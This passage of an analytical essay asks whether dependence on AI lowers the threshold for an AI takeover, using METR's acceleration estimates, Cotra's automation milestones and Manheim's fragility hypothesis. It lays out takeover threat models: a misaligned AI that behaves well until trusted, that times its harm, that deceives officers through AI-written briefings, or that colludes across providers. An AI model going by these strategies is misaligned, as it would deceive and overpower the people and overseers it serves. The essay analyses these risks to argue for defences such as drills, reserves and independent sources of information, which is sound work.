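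The estimate is less firm than the interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and is only 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the analysis behind this conclusion is among the missing parts.

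Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling in the pace of AI progress would imply. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. AI capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If the speedup came only from algorithms, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, AI must have multiplied the labour by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or by four to nine. Cotra settles on about ten because the easiest improvements get used up. If this compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

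Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that none of this measures adoption. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and a hospital doesn't rewrite its procedures just because a model scores twice as well. Still, the difference in pace is striking. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the doubling time for the length of coding task that AI can handle at about three and a half months. At that rate, the task length would grow roughly fortyfold in the 19 months the hospital group takes to lose its margin.

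Dependence brings a takeover forward by less when AI improves faster, as the earlier example showed. The table uses the same invented capability scale. AI starts at 60 and a takeover needs 100, but this time the threshold drops to 80 only when the 19-month margin runs out.

| Growth in AI capability | Takeover possible if the threshold stays at 100 | Takeover possible if it drops to 80 after 19 months | Time lost to dependence |
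|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points a year | After 4 years | After 2 years | 2 years |
| 20 points a year | After 2 years | After 19 months | 5 months |

This assumes that better AI doesn't make people hand over work sooner. If it does, and the margin runs out in 10 months instead of 19, a takeover becomes possible after one year in the faster case, a full year earlier than it would without dependence. So the two sides could accept METR's numbers and still disagree about the thesis because they disagree about whether better AI shortens T.

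#### An opponent that waits

Unlike accidents, which happen at random times, a misaligned AI system could choose when to cause harm. Russia wasted some of its leverage over Germany by starting to cut off the gas in June, months before winter. An AI system that managed a hospital's stocks would know roughly how long they would last, and might know when the last person who could order by hand had retired. It would have good reason to behave well until then. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations will trust AI with important decisions only after it has done well in less important ones. That would catch an incompetent system, but not one that deliberately behaved well until it was trusted. They regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI to help detect it.

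Waiting is risky for the AI too. Companies replace their models often, sometimes within a year, and a system that expects to be retired in 12 months can't wait 19 months for a fallback to decay. It would have to act early, while people could still manage without it, or rely on its successors to share its goals. Faster AI development shortens the time each model is in use, which supports the skeptic's case, though less so if each new model learns from the old one's outputs.

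Detection also takes time, even when people are looking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Few hospitals or tax offices monitor their fallbacks as closely as Anthropic monitors its models.

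### Drills, reserves and a second provider

The hospital group's easiest option is to switch off the AI ordering system at one site for a day. This wouldn't preserve much skill, but the group could measure τ instead of guessing it. Wickens recommends letting people experience a failure in training, so that a real one isn't their first. He also recommends showing them what the machine is doing and why. In a review of 15 studies, such explanations reduced the harm from automation failures in 12 and increased it in none.

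Preserving the skill itself takes regular practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration already recommends that pilots fly by hand more often when they aren't busy. Park and colleagues simulated a rule that people do a fifth of their work without AI. With AI capability set at 0.90, the rule raised average skill from 0.16 to 0.31, which they describe as preserving 92% more capability. But 0.31 is well below 0.5, their threshold for resilience. Reaching 0.5 took two days of practice in every five.

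They put the cost of an AI-free day at about 20% of that day's output, so one day a week would cost 4% of the total. The price rises as AI improves. If AI makes staff m times as productive and they do a share p of their work without it, the lost output is

p × (1 − 1 ÷ m)

With p at one-fifth, the lost output is 4% when AI makes people 1.25 times as productive and 16% when it makes them five times as productive. The pressure to cancel practice days is therefore greatest when AI is most useful, which is also when people are most likely to give it all their work. The group would lose less output by keeping a small team that always works by hand. If that team were 5% of staff, the loss would be 4% even with AI that made everyone else five times as productive, and the team could teach the others in an emergency.

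Reserves can include services as well as stored goods. Since 2021, Sweden has required its largest banks to keep offering cash services, even though few people there still pay in cash. The banks would rather not bear the cost, but people who still have some cash can buy food for a while if card payments fail.

A second AI provider would do the most to shorten the time needed to replace an AI system, provided users had practised the switch. Since January 2025, EU rules have required banks to plan how they would leave suppliers of critical technology, and to test those plans. The Pentagon had not rehearsed a switch before it spent seven months replacing Claude. But a second model may have the same flaw as the first, so it can't fully replace people who know how to do the work.

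Whether all this is worth paying for depends on who bears the loss. Suppose the payments system that costs society $10 million for each day it is down could have a fallback, costing $20 million a year, that cuts the substitution time from 180 days to three. The fallback would save $1.77 billion in a failure, so it pays for itself if the chance of a failure is just over 1% a year. But if the company that runs the system bears only a tenth of the loss, it will pay for the fallback only if it thinks the chance is above 11% a year.

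Governments could close that gap by requiring fallbacks or paying for them. Kapoor and Narayanan have argued for such spending on resilience since their first essay, and in 2026 they called the US government's record on it underwhelming. They blame slow legislation and the number of agencies that would have to cooperate. An AI system that helps a hospital set its budget could also recommend cancelling the drills, which would look like good advice in most years.

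## Do the barriers fail separately or together?

Skeptics of the lowered-threshold thesis don't need any single barrier to be perfect, because an AI that got past one might still be stopped by another. A misaligned AI trying to take over would have to get past rival providers, courts and police, the workers who keep its machines running, and the engineers trying to replace it.

If it has to get past all four, the takeover threshold is the capability needed for the hardest one:

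C* = max(c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄)

On the invented capability scale used earlier, overcoming rival providers might take 70 points, the police 90, maintenance workers 100 and repair crews 60. The threshold would be the highest figure, 100. Automating the police might cut their figure to 50, but the threshold would stay at 100 because the AI still couldn't manage without maintenance workers. If robots cut the maintenance workers' figure to 65 while the police remained human, the threshold would fall to 90. Both changes together would lower it to 70. So dependence can weaken one barrier for years without making a takeover any easier, until a change elsewhere in the economy suddenly makes the earlier loss matter.

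The formula favors the skeptic because it treats the barriers as separate. In practice, each one relies on other people or systems to work.

| Barrier | What it presupposes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Many providers | Some capable models stay loyal to their users | The models share a flaw or collude |
| Legal title and formal authority | Enforcers obey the people who hold the title | AI does the enforcing, or controls what the enforcers hear |
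| Human maintenance and supply | The AI can't replace the workers, and they know when to refuse | Robots do the work, or people do it under threat or unawares |
| Recovery | Repairers can work outside the failed system | Repairers need the same AI for advice, messages and spare parts |

### Automated enforcement

Automating the police and armed forces would weaken all four barriers. A loyal model can report that another company's model has gone wrong, but somebody still has to enter the data centre and shut it down. Repair crews need somebody to let them in, and power-station workers can strike only as long as nobody forces them back to work. If the police and soldiers in all these situations were AI systems from the same model family, a single flaw could defeat every barrier, much as a flaw shared across providers' models removes most of the benefit of having more providers.

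Human enforcers protect a society partly because they can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The KGB's Alpha unit was assigned to storm the Russian parliament building, but its officers refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day. In an army of machines, there might be no one to refuse. But machines that reliably followed the constitution would not help human plotters, so automation could make some coups harder.

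The problem can begin well before robots carry weapons. A police force might have only human officers and still use AI to take emergency calls, choose which car to send and summarise the evidence. Those officers can catch a false report only if they have some other way of checking it. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a computer warning that five American missiles were on their way. He judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. An officer who got all their information from one AI system would have no separate source like the radar to check it against.

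Voters may also object to armed machines. In late 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police kill with remotely controlled robots in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests.

### How far have armed forces gone?

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly a shortage of soldiers can push an army towards machines. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reported in February that machines were increasingly holding Ukraine's front line. *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (The Cipher Brief, 2026) describes an operation in which ground robots broke into enemy lines and cleared the way for infantry. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an assault without infantry. Russian drones stopped the robots, but Ukraine is building tens of thousands more.

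Even in an attack without soldiers, people can still be steering the machines remotely. McAuliffe (2026) reports in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that both armies in Ukraine use AI to help drones navigate, recognise targets and home in on them. McAuliffe thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years, but says it hasn't arrived. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to choose and strike targets independently have already appeared, but only in a few places.

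The United States is reorganising its forces to use more such machines. In June, President Trump told the military and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In September, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) obtained a November 30 memo that aims for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027 (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating the command requires a law, but the memo says Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

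The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems, but it doesn't specify how autonomous those systems will be. A single headquarters could apply the same safety rules to every service, but it could also lead them all to buy the same control software. The country would then have fewer independent forces to use against one that went wrong.

For now, the American military is mostly human. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft spending bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), provides about $117 billion for active-duty personnel in the Army, Navy and Marine Corps alone. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee complained that the armed forces had been slow to apply the lessons of recent wars.

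#### Where people still decide

A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it has never clearly defined that phrase, and it doesn't require a person to approve every strike. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there isn't even an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon.

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the rule more specific in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, stop them and take manual control. The systems would also have to record how they selected their targets. The draft forbids using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not for nuclear targeting. It also urges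 the Pentagon to take full advantage of autonomous weapons. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

International rules are further off. At a UN conference in Geneva on November 21, governments agreed to work out a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but didn't commit to making it binding. The conference decides by consensus, according to ABC News, so any one country can block an agreement.

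### What happens when people can't help?

Ajeya Cotra expects automation to go much further than this. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she compares how much a sector would produce without its people and how much it would produce without its AI. Let Y(H, A) be a sector's output when it has both, and put a zero in place of whichever one is missing. Cotra's three milestones are then

Adequacy: Y(0, A) > 0

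Parity: Y(0, A) > Y(H, 0)

Supremacy: Y(0, A) > Y(H, A)

Farming hasn't reached adequacy. Losing its machines would probably cut yields by well over 90%, but without people the machines would sit idle and yields would fall to zero. At supremacy, removing the people would raise output. Chess has already reached this point, because a human partner can only slow a chess computer down.

Cotra wouldn't be shocked if AI research had already reached adequacy. She expects parity perhaps two years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. AI systems would then need far less data to learn skills such as mining, electrical engineering and chipmaking. After that, supremacy in AI production, which includes everything from power stations to chip plants, would mainly require building enough robots and putting AI in enough places.

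She thinks AI that surpassed people in all of that would also beat them in practically any physical contest with a measurable result, including blowing things up. By then every country would rely entirely on an automated military, and AI systems could trivially take over the world if they wanted to.

This conclusion depends on what governments choose as well as on what AI can do. Many rulers have accepted a weaker army to reduce the risk of a coup. Saudi Arabia, for example, keeps a National Guard separate from its regular army, partly so that neither can seize power alone. A government could keep human soldiers at its data centres and armouries even after machines had become better at the job. But that would put it at a disadvantage against countries that used machines, and if people really were useless in any physical contest, the soldiers couldn't stop much.

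Only other AI systems could then protect people. Cotra's word "trivial" fits best if the systems act together, since rival AI armies might be very hard for each other to beat. But people would still have to hope that the winning side was loyal to them, which is an extreme form of the global vulnerability that Carlsmith describes.

### Do complex societies become fragile or better protected?

Dependence could also weaken the barriers when no AI system is trying to defeat them. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that some future invention may by default destroy the civilisation that makes it. Manheim thinks harmless inventions could have the same effect if enough of them pile up, because each new system relies on others. If this continues indefinitely, a shock large enough to bring everything down becomes almost certain.

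A simple model shows why. If a system needs all n of its parts, and each part fails independently with probability F, the whole system fails with probability

1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

If each part has a 1% chance of failing independently and the system needs every part, a system of three parts fails about 3% of the time and a system of fifty parts about 39% of the time. Farms once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could often borrow from a neighbour. Many now need satellite positioning, specialised chips and software on distant servers. If the servers fail, a dairy farmer may not know what feed is left.

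Manheim argues that a complex system collapses only if people have lost the simpler alternatives, failures are rare enough for the system's complexity to outgrow anyone's ability to repair it, and failures spread or have a common cause. Common causes can be hard to see. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint got pigment from the same factory. The Spectre security flaw affected processors from different companies because they all used a similar trick to run faster. A government with five AI providers could likewise discover that all five share a weakness.

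Skeptics can reply that governments guard a service more closely as it becomes more important. After a 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress made reliability standards for the American grid mandatory. The Senate committee proposed manual control of weapons, and a central record of failures and near misses, before any comparable disaster with military AI. AI could also help engineers find hidden weaknesses. Manheim accepts that his hypothesis would fail if fragility became easy to find or society became rich enough to afford plenty of spare capacity.

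Strictly, closer protection doesn't contradict the lowered-threshold thesis, which holds everything else about the society fixed. It could still cancel the effect:

change in C* = points gained from protection − points lost to dependence

If dependence lowers the takeover threshold by 6 points a year and protection raises it by 4, the threshold falls by 2 points a year. If protection raises it by 8 instead, the threshold rises by 2, even though the thesis that dependence makes a takeover easier is still true.

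Manheim doubts that the incentive to protect is strong enough, since companies bear only part of the loss when they fail. Moderate prevention may even make matters worse, because failures become rarer and systems can grow more complex before the next one. Governments economise too. The Pentagon office that would test autonomous weapons under the Senate draft faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

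Manheim's argument is about collapse rather than takeover, but it also counts against relying on recovery as a barrier.

### Testing the barriers in four cases

To separate dependence from raw capability, imagine the same AI trying to take over two societies that differ only in how much they rely on AI. Dependence makes the difference when

C*(D) ≤ C < C*(0)

An AI whose strength falls between the two societies' thresholds can take over the dependent society but not the other. If the thresholds are 70 for the dependent society and 100 for the other, an AI at 85 wins only because of dependence, while an AI at 110 wins in both.

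| Case | Barriers that stand | Barriers that fall or weaken | What does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider's model turns against its users today | All four, though recovery may be slow | None completely | Neither is enough for a takeover |
| Several providers share a flaw | Human enforcers and maintenance workers | Many providers, and much of recovery | Dependence |
| AI does most office work but little physical work | Maintenance, and human control of weapons | Law and recovery, and maintenance if workers don't know whom they serve | Dependence |
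| AI also runs armed forces and industry | Rival AI systems, if they are loyal | Law, maintenance and recovery | Dependence or capability, depending on how strong the AI is |

If the most widely used model began sabotaging its users' work tomorrow, the damage could be enormous. Faults hidden in the code it had written would remain after customers had switched to another provider, and some customers would need months to switch. But other companies' models could help look for the faults, and people could cut the power to the provider's data centres. Police and soldiers would still take their orders from people. The sabotage might put the provider out of business, but it almost certainly wouldn't bring down the government.

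A flaw shared by several providers is more dangerous, because losing one barrier weakens the next. Suppose every quick replacement for a payments system has the same flaw, and a replacement without it takes six months instead of three days. Shutting the system down would then cost sixty times as much, which a minister would have to weigh before ordering it. The people repairing the system would also struggle to find an AI model they could trust to help.

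At AI's present level, this would probably lead to a long and damaging crisis rather than a takeover, since people still do the policing and the repairs. The flawed models might also share nothing except their mistakes. Most of the damage would come from dependence, because the same models could do little harm to a country that hardly used them.

Automated office work gives the thesis its best support. Suppose AI systems write the orders, pay the wages, schedule the trains and handle nearly all official messages, while people still drive the trains and serve in the army. An AI that could not defeat that army might still be able to misdirect it. If officials wrote and checked their own orders, the same AI would have to break in and impersonate thousands of people who knew each other.

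Keeping control would be harder than gaining it, because the AI would have to go on fooling people who could overthrow it. Say that each officer with an independent source of information has a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of discovering the deception and convincing the rest. If n officers have such sources, the deception survives for m months with probability

0.999^(n × m)

It has about a 0.2% chance of lasting six months with 1,000 such officers, and a 74% chance with 50. The numbers are invented, and officers who read the same AI-written briefings wouldn't count as independent. But they suggest that a country could protect itself fairly cheaply by making sure many of its officers can talk to each other and to the government without going through AI.

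Once AI also runs the armed forces and industry, it may no longer need help from people who could stop helping if they learned they had been deceived. Robots would repair the power stations, and there would be no human soldiers left to change sides. If the systems are misaligned and can act together, no barrier that depends on people would remain.

This last case may not support the thesis at all, even though it seems to support it most clearly. AI that is better than people at every kind of physical production might also defeat a society that had never used it in factories. If so, C is already above C*(0), and someone can accept Cotra's conclusion that takeover would be trivial and still reject the claim that dependence makes it easier.

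The thesis is stronger if armies automate before industry does. Flying a drone and recognising a soldier take much less ability than running a chip plant, and war gives governments a reason to automate quickly. A fairly ordinary AI in charge of an automated army could force people to keep the power stations running long before robots could replace them. If the country still had human soldiers, the AI would have to persuade them to force people to work.
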